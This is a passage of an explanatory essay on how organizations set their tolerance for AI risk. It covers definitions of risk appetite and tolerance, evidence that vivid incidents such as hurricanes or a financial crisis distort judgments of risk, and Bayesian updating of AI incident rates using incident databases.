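# Eliciting an organization's tolerance for AI risk without anchoring on vivid incidents

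## What it means for an organization to tolerate an AI risk

An organization that builds or uses artificial intelligence accepts some chance of harm whenever it puts a system to work. A hospital that uses software to sort referrals, for example, accepts that the software will sometimes misplace an urgent one. Risk management means deciding which of these risks to accept, reduce or refuse. Part of the work is technical, because someone has to find out how often a system fails and what happens when it does. The rest is a judgment about what the organization values and what it could survive, which can't be determined by testing the system.

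Outside authorities mostly don't set an organization's tolerance for AI risk either. *Framing Risk* (2023), a chapter of the voluntary AI framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), prescribes no tolerance. NIST advises organizations to follow any tolerance set by law or sector rules, and otherwise to define a reasonable one themselves. The chapter comes closest to a fixed limit when it advises halting development and deployment where severe harm is already occurring or catastrophic risks are present, until someone can manage the risk. Otherwise, an organization has to ask its own directors, executives and specialists. Elicitation is a structured way of asking people for a judgment or preference so that others can record, compare and use it. Organizations tend to take up the question just after a widely reported incident, of which there were several in 2026,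 and the answer may then reflect the news more than the organization's values.

### The basic terms

NIST defines risk as a combination of an event's probability and the magnitude of its consequences. A *risk estimate* is therefore a belief about how likely a harm is and how severe it would be, and that belief can be wrong.

*Risk capacity* is the largest loss an organization could bear and still survive or meet its obligations. Capacity may be hard to measure, but the organization does not choose it. The idea is most developed in banking. The Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial authorities, wrote *Principles for An Effective Risk Appetite Framework* (2013) for banks and insurers. The document ties capacity to an institution's current resources and to what it owes regulators, depositors and customers.

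An organization chooses both its risk appetite and its risk tolerance. *Risk appetite* is the broad amount and kind of risk it is willing to take in pursuit of its aims. *Risk tolerance* is the limit of acceptable risk for a particular harm or activity, stated precisely enough that the organization can tell when it has exceeded that limit. *Understanding and Communicating Risk Appetite* (Rittenberg and Martens, 2012) gives an example of turning an appetite into a tolerance. A company with a low appetite for risky ventures might refuse any new line of business that carries more than a 5% risk of cutting operating earnings by more than 5% over ten years. An analyst can check whether a venture is within this tolerance because the limit specifies a probability, a size of loss and a period, which "low appetite" does not.

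It is easy to overrate a precise tolerance statement, though. An article from ISACA, a professional association for IT governance, gives the example of a travel company with a customer-service chatbot. The company accepts "a moderate level of risk" in general, and its tolerance statement sets an error rate below 1% on bookings and inquiries. Later in the article, the target for incorrect responses is below 0.5% of interactions. The example is only an illustration, but it shows how readily people write down a number before they have settled on it. An error rate also leaves out severity, because it counts a wrong museum opening time the same as a wrong visa rule.

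A *restriction* is a rule that limits what an AI system may do, or whether the organization may develop or use it at all.

### Rival definitions

Standards and authors define these terms differently. NIST's online glossary entry *risk tolerance* collects ten differently worded definitions from US government publications. Most describe a level of risk that an organization will accept or is ready to bear. One describes a different idea, an acceptable variance in performance, even though the same publication also supplies one of the other definitions. NIST's *Revision Now Available for Public Comment* (2026) announced a draft revision of that publication in October, with updated sections on risk capacity, among other topics.

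Sources even disagree about whether appetite or tolerance is the wider limit. The UK Government's *Risk Appetite Guidance Note* (2021) defined appetite as the level of risk at which an organization aims to operate and tolerance as the level at which it is willing to operate, which naturally makes tolerance wider. (The government has since deleted the note as out of date, according to the web page of its risk management manual, the *Orange Book*.) Rittenberg and Martens, writing for COSO, an American body that issues guidance on internal control, treat appetite as the wider limit. They define tolerance as the acceptable variation around an objective and appetite as the limit beyond which an organization should take no more risk. Yet in one of their own examples, a lender's appetite for loan losses stops at 0.25% of its portfolio and serious remedial action starts at 0.28%, which puts tolerance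 outside appetite. COSO (2020) has since published newer guidance. The Financial Stability Board noted the confusion over the terms and stopped using "tolerance" entirely.

This matters for elicitation because two directors can agree to "a tolerance of 5%" when one means the point at which to start worrying and the other means the point at which to stop. From here on, "tolerance" means the point at which to stop. Boultwood (2025) describes it similarly, as the specific maximum risk an organization is willing to take.

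### From estimate to restriction

An organization estimates the risk of a proposed use, compares the estimate with its tolerance for the harm involved, and weighs the benefit of going ahead. It then restricts the use, accepts the remaining risk, or adds safeguards and estimates the risk again.

The international standard vocabulary, which the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Risk Management* (2022) reproduces in full, distinguishes *risk analysis*, which determines the level of risk, from *risk evaluation*, which compares that level with the organization's criteria. *Risk treatment* comes next and includes abandoning the activity, changing the likelihood or consequences of harm, sharing the loss through insurance, and keeping the risk by an informed decision. The vocabulary attaches tolerance to *residual* risk, the risk that remains after treatment, so the organization's limit applies to the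 risk estimated with safeguards in place.

For AI, NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) separates the same tasks. One is to determine and document the organization's risk tolerances. Another is to document the likelihood and magnitude of each impact, drawing on past uses of similar systems, public incident reports and outside feedback. The entry on tolerances does not mention incident reports. A later task is to check whether the system's residual risk exceeds the organization's tolerance.

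Some older industries set numerical limits on risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) cites American aviation, where failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than 1 in a billion per flight-hour. The British nuclear regulator treats a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Developers of the most advanced AI systems more often use capability thresholds, levels of AI ability that trigger further safeguards, as a stand-in for such limits.

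Weighing the benefit is the least clear-cut step. The CMSWire trade article *Do You Know the Difference Between Risk Tolerance and Risk Appetite* points out that a company deciding whether to enter a new market cautiously, at full scale or with a partner may choose badly if it compares only the risks. Some organizations write the benefit into the limit itself. In an example from Rittenberg and Martens, a maker of wood products aims for one flaw per 1,000 board feet but lets production staff accept up to 1.5 if cheaper materials save at least 10% of the cost. This works for wood products, but Ziosi and colleagues judge cost-benefit analysis poorly suited to safety-critical decisions under high uncertainty, where some harms have no price and many fall on the public. For such decisions, a tolerance set separately from the benefit has an advantage, because the appeal of a product cannot raise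 it unnoticed.

### One ban, two causes

Suppose a company must decide whether to let an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks with little step-by-step direction, answer customers without an employee checking its replies. The company worries that the agent will reveal one customer's records to another. It puts the chance of this at 2% a year and will accept up to 5%. The agent also saves a lot of money, so the company lets it work unsupervised. Then another firm's agent leaks customer records, and the news covers it for a week. The company bans unsupervised replies. The table uses invented figures to show how the company might have reached that decision.

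| Situation | Estimated chance per year | Tolerance per year | Estimate divided by tolerance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the news | 2% | 5% | 0.4 | Unsupervised replies allowed |
| The estimate rises | 10% | 5% | 2 | Ban |
| The tolerance falls | 2% | 1% | 2 | Ban |
| Both change | 10% | 1% | 10 | Ban |

Whether the agent is over the limit depends only on the ratio of the estimate to the tolerance, so doubling the estimate has the same effect as halving the tolerance. An observer can't tell from the ban alone which of the two changed, and the directors who voted for it may not know either.

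If the company imposed the ban because its estimate of the risk rose, new evidence can lower that estimate again. Its engineers might find that the other firm's agent had access to a shared database that their own agent cannot reach. The estimate would then return to about 2%, and the ban should end. But if the company imposed the ban because its tolerance fell, the same finding would give it no reason to end the ban, since its estimate never rose.

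A lower tolerance also has consequences beyond the agent. Suppose the company's human staff have a 3% chance each year of making the same mistake. That risk was acceptable under the old limit of 5% but exceeds a limit of 1%, so a company that is serious about the 1% has to restrict its call centre as well. If it does not intend to, the 1% probably does not describe how much it minds the harm. However, NIST stresses that tolerance is specific to the application and the use, and a company might have grounds for holding a machine to a stricter standard than a person, for instance because its customers would forgive the person sooner. But those grounds existed before the other firm's leak, so they do not explain why the company lowered its limit afterwards.

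### What an incident can properly change

An incident shows that a certain failure is possible, provides some evidence of how often it happens, and may reveal that the damage is larger than anyone had assumed. It is often right to revise the risk estimate in response, by an amount that depends on how similar the organization's systems are to the one that failed and how many other systems ran without trouble.

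Tolerance depends on different things, such as the company's reserves, its obligations and its regard for its customers' privacy, and another firm's leak changes none of these. Decision theory makes a similar distinction between probabilities, which depend on evidence about what will happen, and utilities, which express how good or bad an outcome would be. Someone who lets a single event change both risks counting it twice. In the last row of the table, one news story has raised the estimate fivefold and lowered the tolerance fivefold, changing the ratio between them by a factor of twenty-five.

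Incidents can also lead to changes that do affect an organization's tolerance. A legislature may pass a new law, or an insurer may withdraw cover. A company that has just paid for a leak of its own has less capacity to absorb further losses and may have to lower its limits. In each case, the company can name the law, the lost cover or the lost money as the reason for the change.

Three habits of judgment make the separation hard to keep. *Availability* is judging how frequent something is by how easily examples come to mind. It works fairly well when memorable events are also common, but badly when press coverage determines what people remember. The *recency effect* is giving the latest events more weight than their evidence warrants, as when a manager has five years of failure logs but forms a view from the last month. *Anchoring*, in the strict sense, is when a number seen earlier pulls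 a later estimate toward it. A director who has just read that an agent failed in 12% of test runs may give a higher figure for a different probability than one who has read 2%.

People also use "anchoring" more loosely, to mean tying a judgment to one salient case, and decision-makers "anchor on" an incident in this loose sense. The two senses call for different precautions. A story with no figures cannot anchor anyone in the strict sense, however frightening it is, and the remedy for its influence is to show people more cases. More cases will not help if a questionnaire has "for example, 1%" printed beside the answer box, because that figure can anchor people in the strict sense even when no incident is mentioned.

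People asked without preparation how they feel about a risk tend to give answers that mix their beliefs with their values. The Bureau of Indian Standards vocabulary has a separate term for this, *risk perception*, which reflects a person's needs, issues, knowledge, beliefs and values. An elicitation has to separate the beliefs from the values.

An incident is in itself a reason to change a tolerance only when it helps people understand the harm they were judging. People often set limits on harms they have never seen. A board may have accepted a 5% chance of a privacy breach while picturing a fine and a letter of apology. It then reads about a customer whose violent former partner found her new address through such a breach. The probability need not have changed, and the board might even have listed "physical danger to customers" among the possible consequences. But it hadn't understood what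 those words meant, and a lower tolerance after the incident may express its values better than the old one did.

Learning of this kind differs from discovering a consequence that nobody had considered. Rittenberg and Martens describe a company that ignored many health and safety rules because the fines cost less than compliance. It had not fully understood that the government might shut down its operations. The company had misjudged the severity of the risk, and it could correct that mistake without changing its values. It is harder to tell insight from alarm, because the two feel much the same to the people experiencing them. It helps to ask whether the board would apply the new limit to the same harm from a duller cause, such as a misaddressed envelope, and whether it still holds to the limit some months later, though neither answer is conclusive.

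Distortions can also make an organization too tolerant of a risk. After a year without incidents, people can't easily recall examples of a harm, so availability makes it seem rarer than it is. Boultwood observes that organizations often base their first risk indicators on historical data. If that data comes from a calm period, the limits may be too generous. Financial pressure can also raise the tolerance an organization states. Rittenberg and Martens mention a chief executive who said that his organization needed to increase its risk appetite because it expected key measures of profitability to fall or stagnate. We can't tell from that statement alone whether the organization had deliberately changed its aims or was presenting pressure as a preference.

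Comparison with competitors can also loosen an organization's risk limits. Ziosi and colleagues report that many AI developers judge a new system by how much risk it adds to a baseline, such as a rival's model or their own previous one. Each increase can then look small while the total risk grows unnoticed. The Financial Stability Board similarly told banks not to base their risk limits strictly on comparison with their peers.

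## How recent and vivid incidents change decision-makers' judgments

Availability, the ease with which examples come to mind, is the classic explanation of why a vivid incident distorts people's sense of risk. The psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1973) proposed the idea in *Availability* and described the systematic errors it leads to. A year later they gave the example of someone who sees a car overturned by the side of the road and for a while thinks accidents are more likely, even though the road is no more dangerous than before.

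### Judged causes of death

The best-known evidence comes from Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978), in *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*. They asked 111 college students and 77 members of the League of Women Voters, a civic group, to compare pairs of causes of death and say which killed more Americans and how many times more. Participants usually chose correctly when one cause was at least twice as common as the other, but they made some large errors. Strokes killed 85% more people than all accidents combined, yet only 20% of the students chose strokes. On average, the students thought accidental deaths were 25 times as common as deaths from strokes. They also thought tornadoes killed more people than asthma, although asthma killed about 20 times as many.

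Lichtenstein and colleagues concluded that people overestimate dramatic causes of death, which newspapers cover heavily, and underestimate "quiet killers" such as diabetes. In a later experiment, they described these biases to participants and asked them to avoid making the same errors, but the participants couldn't. Asking directors to ignore last week's news may therefore not protect an elicitation.

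The conclusion about dramatic deaths became standard in textbooks, but it has not replicated well. Pachur (2024), in *The perception of dramatic risks*, searched for later studies that had measured both people's judgments and media coverage, and found one from Germany and one from Switzerland. In all three datasets, including the original from 1978, the media gave dramatic causes of death far more attention than their frequency warranted, but people reliably overestimated those causes only in the 1978 data. When Pachur pooled the datasets, the evidence favored no difference between dramatic and undramatic causes. Further analysis suggested that people relied more on deaths among people they knew than on deaths in the news.

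The three groups were small (74, 45 and 85 people), and Pachur compared rankings, which can miss subtler distortions. People also have a lifetime's exposure to heart disease and road accidents, and no one in these studies answered just after a striking event. So a recent incident may still have a temporary effect. But it isn't safe to assume that heavy news coverage of a risk raises people's estimates of it.

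### Companies that a hurricane missed

Isolating the effect of a recent incident on people who manage risk for a living requires an event that alarms them without telling them anything new about the danger. *Do managers overreact to salient risks?* (Dessaint and Matray, 2017) uses hurricanes. Hurricanes have struck the US mainland about twice a year since 1850, with no upward or downward trend, and a strike in one place does not make another strike nearby more likely over the following two years. So a company that a hurricane narrowly misses is in as much danger afterwards as it was before.

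Dessaint and Matray couldn't observe how likely managers thought a disaster was, so they looked at how much cash companies held. Companies keep cash partly as a buffer against sudden losses, and managers tend to hold more when they start to worry about such a loss. The study covered the quarterly accounts of 11,948 companies and 15 hurricanes between 1989 and 2008 that each did more than $5 billion of damage. It compared companies with headquarters in undamaged counties close to the disaster zone with companies farther away. The nearby counties were on average 35 miles from the closest damaged county, where the damage was usually slight, and 390 miles from the worst-hit one. Comparing changes in cash over the same months removed the effect of anything that affected companies across the whole country.

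After a hurricane, nearby companies increased their cash by up to about 1.1 percentage points of total assets relative to distant ones, or roughly $15 million each. The increase peaked two to three quarters after the hurricane, around the start of the next season, then shrank until it was no longer detectable after 21 months. Managers' mentions of hurricane risk in regulatory filings followed the same course. At the peak, nearby companies were 62% more likely than usual to mention it, although the usual rate was only 1.3%. The companies that mentioned it also added about three times as much cash.

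Companies reacted almost as strongly to their second near miss as to their first, but they didn't react to the third or any later ones.

The managers' reaction would not be a mistake if they had learned something from the hurricane or if it had affected their business indirectly. Dessaint and Matray tested several such explanations.

| Other explanation | What should then happen | What Dessaint and Matray found |
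|---|---|---|
| One hurricane makes another nearby more likely | Later strikes cluster near earlier ones | No link over the next two years |
| Managers learn how likely hurricanes are | The extra cash shrinks slowly, over many years | It was gone after 21 months |
| Managers learn how costly hurricanes are | The extra cash stays | It was gone after 21 months |
| The damage changes business in the region | Sales or investment change, and cash rises after every hurricane | No such change, and no extra cash from the third near miss on |
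| Banks in the region lend less | New business loans fall | They rose |
| Insurance becomes more expensive | Companies that rely on insurance add the most cash | Companies more likely to insure themselves reacted more |

Suppose a manager believes that the yearly chance of a hurricane strike is 6%, give or take 3 percentage points. If the manager is learning from experience, one hurricane should raise that estimate to about 7.5%. A quiet year should then lower it only to about 7.41%, because the manager would have expected a quiet year anyway. At that rate, half of the increase would still remain after eight years.

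Two further tests make regional effects an even less likely explanation. Dessaint and Matray identified 614 companies that were vulnerable to hurricanes but on average 444 miles from the one that had just struck. These companies also added cash, though less of it. American companies in earthquake zones added cash after 11 severe earthquakes in other countries, although those earthquakes carried no information about the danger in the United States.

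The size of the mistake is harder to estimate. Companies hit by a hurricane lost $14 million in market value on average, and nearby companies had about a 6% chance of being hit, so their expected loss was less than $1 million. Dessaint and Matray compared this with the $15 million of extra cash and concluded that the managers' sense of the risk was badly distorted. The comparison probably overstates the distortion, because a company doesn't spend the cash it sets aside, and a reserve meant to cover a $14 million loss has to be about that large however unlikely the loss is. The timing is better evidence of a mistake. If the danger justified the reserve in the first year, it still did two years later, when the reserve was gone.

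Holding the extra cash cost each of these companies a modest amount, about $400,000 in the first year. The extra cash averaged $11 million over that year, and cash earned 0.4% a year while Treasury bills paid 4.1%. Investors seem to have disapproved, since they valued an additional dollar of cash at 29 cents less in these companies than in the distant ones.

Large companies reacted less than small and medium-sized ones. According to Dessaint and Matray, this was partly because they could borrow more easily and depended less on local markets, and partly because they made more decisions collectively. Dessaint and Matray used a crude measure of collective decision-making, how often the word "committee" appeared in a company's filings, but the result gives some support to the idea that group procedures reduce reactions to recent events.

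### Fund managers and shareholder votes

Professional investors react to disasters in a similar way. Alok, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Do Fund Managers Misestimate Climatic Disaster Risk*, found that fund managers near a disaster reduced their holdings of companies in the disaster zone more than distant managers did. According to Ross (2020), in a summary of the study with the same title, the sample consisted of 3,268 American mutual funds between 1995 and 2016. About half were within 100 miles of a disaster zone.

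Funds that most avoided shares in companies from the disaster area performed worse over the next two years, which suggests that their managers were overreacting. If the managers had been acting on better local knowledge of the damage, the shares they avoided should have gone on to do badly. Alok and colleagues found that the overreaction could be especially costly after hurricanes and tornadoes. It weakened with time and with distance from the disaster, and Ross reports that it was also weaker among managers who had been through disasters before.

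Fich and Xu (2025), in *Do salient climatic risks affect shareholder voting?*, examined 357,649 votes that funds cast on environmental proposals at American companies between 2006 and 2020. After a hurricane struck the area where a fund had its headquarters, the fund was more likely to support environmental proposals at companies the hurricane had not touched. LeBow College of Business (2023), summarizing a 2022 draft of the study, puts the increase at 14 percentage points, based on 134 affected funds. The published figure may differ, since at least one other figure changed after the draft. In the draft, the increase disappeared after about three years. Gustafson, He and colleagues (2024) found that institutional investors with shares in disaster-hit companies voted for more climate proposals at other companies in their portfolios, especially when the disaster was recent and large.

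Fich and Xu call the change in voting an overreaction, mainly because share prices responded less favorably when proposals with more support from hurricane-hit funds passed. They are judging from the shareholders' point of view, and say they did not assess the effect on society. They think some fund managers who lived through a hurricane came to care more about environmental harm and were willing to give up some profit to reduce it. They also think some managers were protecting their careers, because their clients had become more concerned about the environment and might have withdrawn their money.

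One result in the draft suggests that the hurricanes affected more than managers' estimates of climate risk. Support for proposals on social issues rose by 14.5 percentage points, about as much as support for environmental ones, while votes on other matters did not change significantly. A hurricane provides no evidence about a company's labor practices, so the managers, or the clients they wanted to please, seem to have cared more for a time about harm to other people in general. But the effect wore off after three years, which suggests that they had not gained a lasting insight into their own values.

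The wish to please clients can also affect decisions about AI. A company may restrict its chatbot after another firm's scandal because its customers are nervous, even though its own directors are not. The cost of losing customers belongs in the risk estimate, and the company can remove the restriction when its customers calm down.

### Fear and the willingness to take risks

Like the ban on unsupervised replies discussed earlier, a rise in cash holdings has two possible explanations. Managers may have assigned a higher probability to a disaster, which is how Dessaint and Matray interpret the rise, or they may have kept the same estimate and become less willing to bear the risk. To tell the two apart, a researcher has to hold the probability constant and see whether people's choices still change.

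*Time Varying Risk Aversion* (Guiso, Sapienza and Zingales, 2017) studied clients of a large Italian bank, which had surveyed them in 2007, before the financial crisis. In June 2009, 666 of them answered the same questions again. One question asked them to imagine a room with two doors, one with 10,000 euros behind it and the other with nothing. They could pick a door or leave by a service door with a known sum, which the interviewer raised step by step until they took it. This gives a rough measure of each client's *certainty equivalent*, the sure amount that a person values as much as a given gamble.

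In 2007 the median client wanted about 4,000 euros to give up the gamble, which was worth 5,000 euros on average. In 2009 about 1,500 euros was enough. On a more general question about their investments, the share of clients who wanted no risk at all, even if it meant low returns, rose from 16% to 43%. After the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed, clients who had become more cautious on this general question sold their risky assets at 5.2% a month, compared with 2.1% for the rest, although the difference was weakly significant.

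A gloomier view of the stock market cannot explain the answers about the doors, because the odds were fifty-fifty in both years. Clients expected somewhat lower returns from shares in 2009, but how much their expectations fell was not significantly linked to how much more cautious they became.

The crisis had also made some clients poorer, which lowered their risk capacity and would have been a good reason to take less risk. Yet the 295 clients who had suffered no financial loss became about as cautious as everyone else. So did pensioners and government employees, whose incomes were fairly safe. The crisis therefore seems to have made people less willing to take a risk even when neither the odds nor their ability to bear a loss had changed much.

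Everyone in the survey lived through the crisis, so there was no unaffected group for comparison. To test whether fear alone could have such an effect, Guiso and colleagues ran an experiment with 249 students at Northwestern University. About half first watched a five-minute scene from the 2005 horror film *Hostel* in which a young man is tortured in a basement. All the students then answered the question about the doors, this time in dollars. The *risk premium* (the gamble's average value minus the certainty equivalent) was $672, or 27%, higher among students who had watched the film. The other students' premium was about half of the gamble's average value, so the certainty equivalent was also about 27% lower among those who had watched the film.

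The effect came entirely from students who disliked horror films. Their average premium was $3,256 if they had watched the scene and $2,124 if they had not. Among students who liked such films, the two figures were almost identical, at $2,437 and $2,435. This makes it more likely that fear was responsible, and not just the interruption of watching a film. Guiso and colleagues left out 27 students who stopped the film within the first minute, and they note that losing these most sensitive people may have made the measured effect too small. The evidence was weaker on the general question about investment risk. The film did not significantly change the average answer on the four-point scale, but it raised the share of students who chose one of the two safer options.

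A torture scene contains no information about a gamble for money, so it gave the students no reason to be more cautious. In the terms used here, fear lowered their tolerance while the risk estimate stayed fixed. Guiso and colleagues leave open the possibility that fear instead drew the students' attention to the bad outcome, so that they gave it more weight than its stated probability of 50%. The difference matters little in practice for an organization, because in either case telling directors the exact probability of a harm will not protect their answers from a recent fright, even one unrelated to AI.

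Other research mostly supports this. Guiso and colleagues cite an experiment by Cohn and colleagues (2015) in which financial professionals who imagined a stock market crash became more fearful and took less risk than those who did not. They also cite a survey by Weber and colleagues (2013) that found no change in the risk attitudes of a British broker's clients during the crisis, even though the clients were investing more cautiously. Guiso and colleagues think the survey found no change because it began in September 2008, when the crisis was already under way and people may already have been afraid. If they are right, an organization that first asks about its risk tolerance after an incident will struggle to tell whether the incident changed the answer.

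It is unclear how long such fear lasts. Guiso and colleagues could not measure this because the euro crisis followed soon after their second survey. They mention evidence that people who lived through the Great Depression remained cautious for decades, much longer than the hurricanes' effects lasted.

### When nothing seems to go wrong

The same mental habits make people underrate a danger they have not seen lately. Dessaint and Matray cite surveys from the 1970s in which homeowners in areas prone to floods and earthquakes bought no insurance because they thought a disaster so unlikely. After a disaster drew their attention to the risk, uninsured homeowners were willing to pay ten times the normal price. Companies may behave similarly. In the hurricane study, companies in at-risk areas generally held no more cash than companies elsewhere when the chance of a strike was below about 10% to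 15%. Dessaint and Matray warn against drawing a causal conclusion from this, but we would expect this pattern if managers ignored hurricanes until one came close.

Hertwig and colleagues (2004) found that people who learn about a risk from their own experience, instead of reading a description of it, tend to give rare events too little weight. This is partly because a short run of experience often contains no rare events. If an AI system has a 2% chance each year of causing a serious leak, an organization that runs it for ten years has an 82% chance of never seeing one. Its engineers might then sincerely report that the system doesn't leak. Directors who know the system only from the news may overrate the same risk. The two groups can disagree sharply when they set a tolerance together, even if both are careful and honest.

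A *near miss*, an event that could have caused serious harm but did not, can also falsely reassure people. Dillon and Tinsley found that people often treat near misses as proof of safety. Suppose a company's AI agent emails customer records to a stranger, but the message bounces because the address contains a typo. A report to the board that "no data was lost" would be accurate, but the board might conclude that the safeguards had worked when the company had only been lucky.

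This seems to conflict with the hurricane study, in which near misses made managers more cautious. One possible explanation is that the hurricanes did terrible damage to others, so the managers could easily picture what they had escaped, whereas a bounced email leaves no visible damage. If so, organizations will tend to overreact to other firms' disasters and underreact to their own near misses, even though the near misses are often better evidence about their own systems.

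Waiting for the news to die down before asking about tolerance may therefore replace one distortion with the other. Experience doesn't clearly solve the problem either. Companies stopped reacting to hurricanes after two near misses, but Dessaint and Matray acknowledge that they can't tell from their results whether these companies had learned to judge the risk accurately or had gone back to ignoring it.

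### Applying this evidence to AI

All of this evidence comes from studies of causes of death, natural disasters, financial markets and laboratory gambles. None of them tested how an AI incident changes an organization's stated tolerance, and there are several reasons to apply them cautiously.

Most importantly, AI risk is less stable than hurricane risk. The managers' reaction in the hurricane study can be called a mistake because the danger stayed the same. AI systems and the tasks people give them change from month to month, so an AI incident may be the first sign of a danger that did not exist a year earlier. A strong reaction could then be correct. How strong it should be depends on how an organization should revise its risk estimate.

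AI incidents can also have causes that many organizations share. A hurricane in Louisiana does not weaken a roof in North Carolina, but two companies may build their customer-service agents on the same underlying model. If that model has a flaw, a failure at one company is direct evidence about the other. Dessaint and Matray took care to rule out connections of this kind, which may be common with AI.

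The studies also measured something other than stated tolerance. Cash reserves, share sales and votes depend on both how large people think a risk is and how willing they are to accept it. Guiso and colleagues came closest to measuring tolerance alone, but they asked individuals about imaginary winnings. A board deciding on AI usually accepts a chance of harm to customers or the public, and its members have to justify the decision to one another. The weaker reaction of large companies to hurricanes suggests that having to justify decisions might reduce the influence of a recent incident, but frightened directors might also alarm each other further.

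Even if the fear is temporary, its consequences may last longer in AI policy than they did in finance. A company can let its cash reserve run down without anyone having to admit it was too large, but a written ban on an AI system stays in force until someone proposes to lift it, and that person may get the blame if something then goes wrong.

Finally, the effects of disasters weakened with distance, but an AI incident has no obvious location. Similarity between organizations may matter in the same way as physical closeness. A bank's directors will probably pay more attention to a failure at another bank than to a worse one at a hospital. They may also know the people involved, which Pachur's results suggest could matter more than press coverage. Their extra attention would be partly justified, because another bank is likely to use AI for similar work and under similar rules. This makes the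 distortion hard to detect, since the incidents that frighten directors most may also be the most informative about their own systems.

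## How far an incident should move a risk estimate

A single incident involving a new technology may be the best evidence anyone has. It can therefore be a mistake for organizations to discount what they have just read, even though the evidence on fear and recent disasters might suggest doing so. Unlike hurricanes, AI has no long, steady record against which to judge an incident, and a product may change while keeping its name. Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, warn researchers not to assume that a system named in 2022 is technically identical to one with the same name in 2026.

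How far an incident should move a risk estimate depends on how much the organization already knew about this kind of failure and how many similar systems ran without it.

### Updating a yearly rate

Engineers who study rare failures in nuclear plants combine these two things with a short formula, which appears in *Distributions*, a reference page from Idaho National Laboratory, an American nuclear research centre. Incidents happen at an unknown yearly rate, λ. A *gamma distribution*, a curve with two parameters, *a* and *b*, describes what the organization believes about λ. Its mean, *a*/*b*, is the current estimate. The organization is about as sure of this estimate as if it had seen *a* incidents in *b* years.

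The number of incidents follows a *Poisson distribution*, which describes events that occur independently of one another at a constant rate. The gamma curve is proportional to λ^(a−1) · e^(−bλ), and the probability of x incidents in t years is proportional to λ^x · e^(−tλ). Multiplying them gives λ^(a+x−1) · e^(−(b+t)λ), which is another gamma curve, with a + x in place of a and b + t in place of b. So the new estimate is:

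new yearly rate = (a + incidents) / (b + years observed)

Kasperek's *Simple Bayesian Updating by Cross-Entropy Minimization* describes this kind of updating at the Leibstadt nuclear plant. Swiss regulation requires the plant to start from industry-wide data and update them with its own failures.

Suppose a company judges that AI agents like its own leak customer records about once in ten years of use. The table shows how one more leak changes the estimate. A deployment-year is one organization running one such agent for a year.

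| Prior evidence | New evidence | Calculation | New yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = 1, b = 10 | None | 1 / 10 | 0.10 |
| a = 1, b = 10 | 1 leak in 2 years | 2 / 12 | 0.167 |
| a = 10, b = 100 | 1 leak in 2 years | 11 / 102 | 0.108 |
| a = 1, b = 10 | 1 leak in 500 deployment-years | 2 / 510 | 0.0039 |
| a = 1, b = 10 | The same, if only 1 leak in 20 is reported | 2 / (10 + 500/20) | 0.057 |

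One leak in two years raises the company's estimate of 0.10 leaks a year by two-thirds if that estimate rested on thin evidence, but by only 8% if it rested on the equivalent of ten leaks in a hundred years. This supports the objection about new technology to a point, since an organization with little evidence should revise its estimate a lot after an incident.

This also provides a check on strong reactions. An incident immediately multiplies the estimate by (a + 1)/a, so the estimate doubles when a is 1 and rises by 10% when a is 10. In the invented example earlier, one leak at another firm pushed a company's estimate from 2% to 10%. That fivefold rise fits the formula only if a was 0.25, meaning the company's 2% was based on the equivalent of a quarter of one incident. The rise would be reasonable if the company had been guessing. If it had real data, it overreacted, unless the leak revealed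 a kind of failure it had not considered.

As with the hurricane estimates, the risk estimate should then fall slowly. It takes eight years without an incident to return from 0.167 to 0.10.

*Exposure* is the amount of use in which the incident could have happened. If the company hears of one leak and also learns that comparable agents have run for 500 deployment-years, its estimate should fall from 0.10 to about 0.004, however shocking the leak was. News stories rarely mention the trouble-free years. But those years should lower the estimate only if someone would have noticed and reported a leak.

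If only one leak in 20 becomes public, 500 deployment-years produce about as many reports as 25 deployment-years would with complete reporting. An analyst should then add 25 to b instead of 500, which raises the estimate nearly fifteenfold, to 0.057. If a company accepts a rate of up to 0.05, the agent would be within its tolerance under complete reporting but would exceed it under this assumption.

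Usually nobody knows what share of incidents becomes public. If one in five does, the estimate would be 0.018. If only one in 100 does, it would be 0.133, which is higher than the estimate before the company heard of the leak. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) recommends calculating bounds that widen with the share of unreported incidents. A range from 0.018 to 0.133 would be enough for a company with a limit of 0.2, but not much help to one with a limit of 0.05, which falls inside the range.

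### Choosing comparable cases

A *base rate* is how often an event occurs in a class of comparable cases, and someone has to define that class. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) offers a template modelled on the way doctors frame clinical questions. It specifies who or what is at risk, what exposes them to the harm, which event to count, and over what period. The company might ask how many AI agents, among those that answer customers unsupervised and can open customer records, show one customer's records to another per deployment-year.

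The same definition has to apply to the failures and the trouble-free years. An agent that can't open customer records can't leak them, so its trouble-free years don't belong in the calculation. A director who wants to keep the agent could include those years to make the rate look tiny, while an opponent could define the class so narrowly that it contained little except the recent leak. Writing the definition down before anyone counts makes both harder to do.

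A question can also be too specific to answer. Mengesha and colleagues treat many partial matches and few full ones as a sign of this. The AI Incident Database's *variant* category is useful for judging whether two failures are alike. Atherton and McGregor define a variant as a distinct incident that involves the same system, substantially similar causes and substantially similar harms.

The organization also has to choose a unit of exposure. *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance* (Santoro, 2026) lists three candidates for a hospital: every output of the AI system, every clinical decision in which it made a recommendation, and every patient encounter in which it was active. A single stay can involve hundreds of outputs, so the same number of injuries can look negligible per output and alarming per patient encounter.

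Shared technology makes exposure even harder to count. Suppose 500 companies run agents on the same model for one year. That provides 500 deployment-years of evidence about mistakes that arise from each company's own setup, but closer to one year of evidence about a flaw in the model that would affect all of them at once.

### What AI incident databases contain

Most organizations have few incidents of their own to count, so they may turn to public databases. Contributors send the AI Incident Database news articles, court filings and other documents, and human editors group these into incidents. The database held 1,460 incidents when Mengesha and colleagues described it in 2026. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor uses language models to sort news stories. It held 9,218 incidents and another 5,312 "hazards", events that could plausibly lead to an incident.

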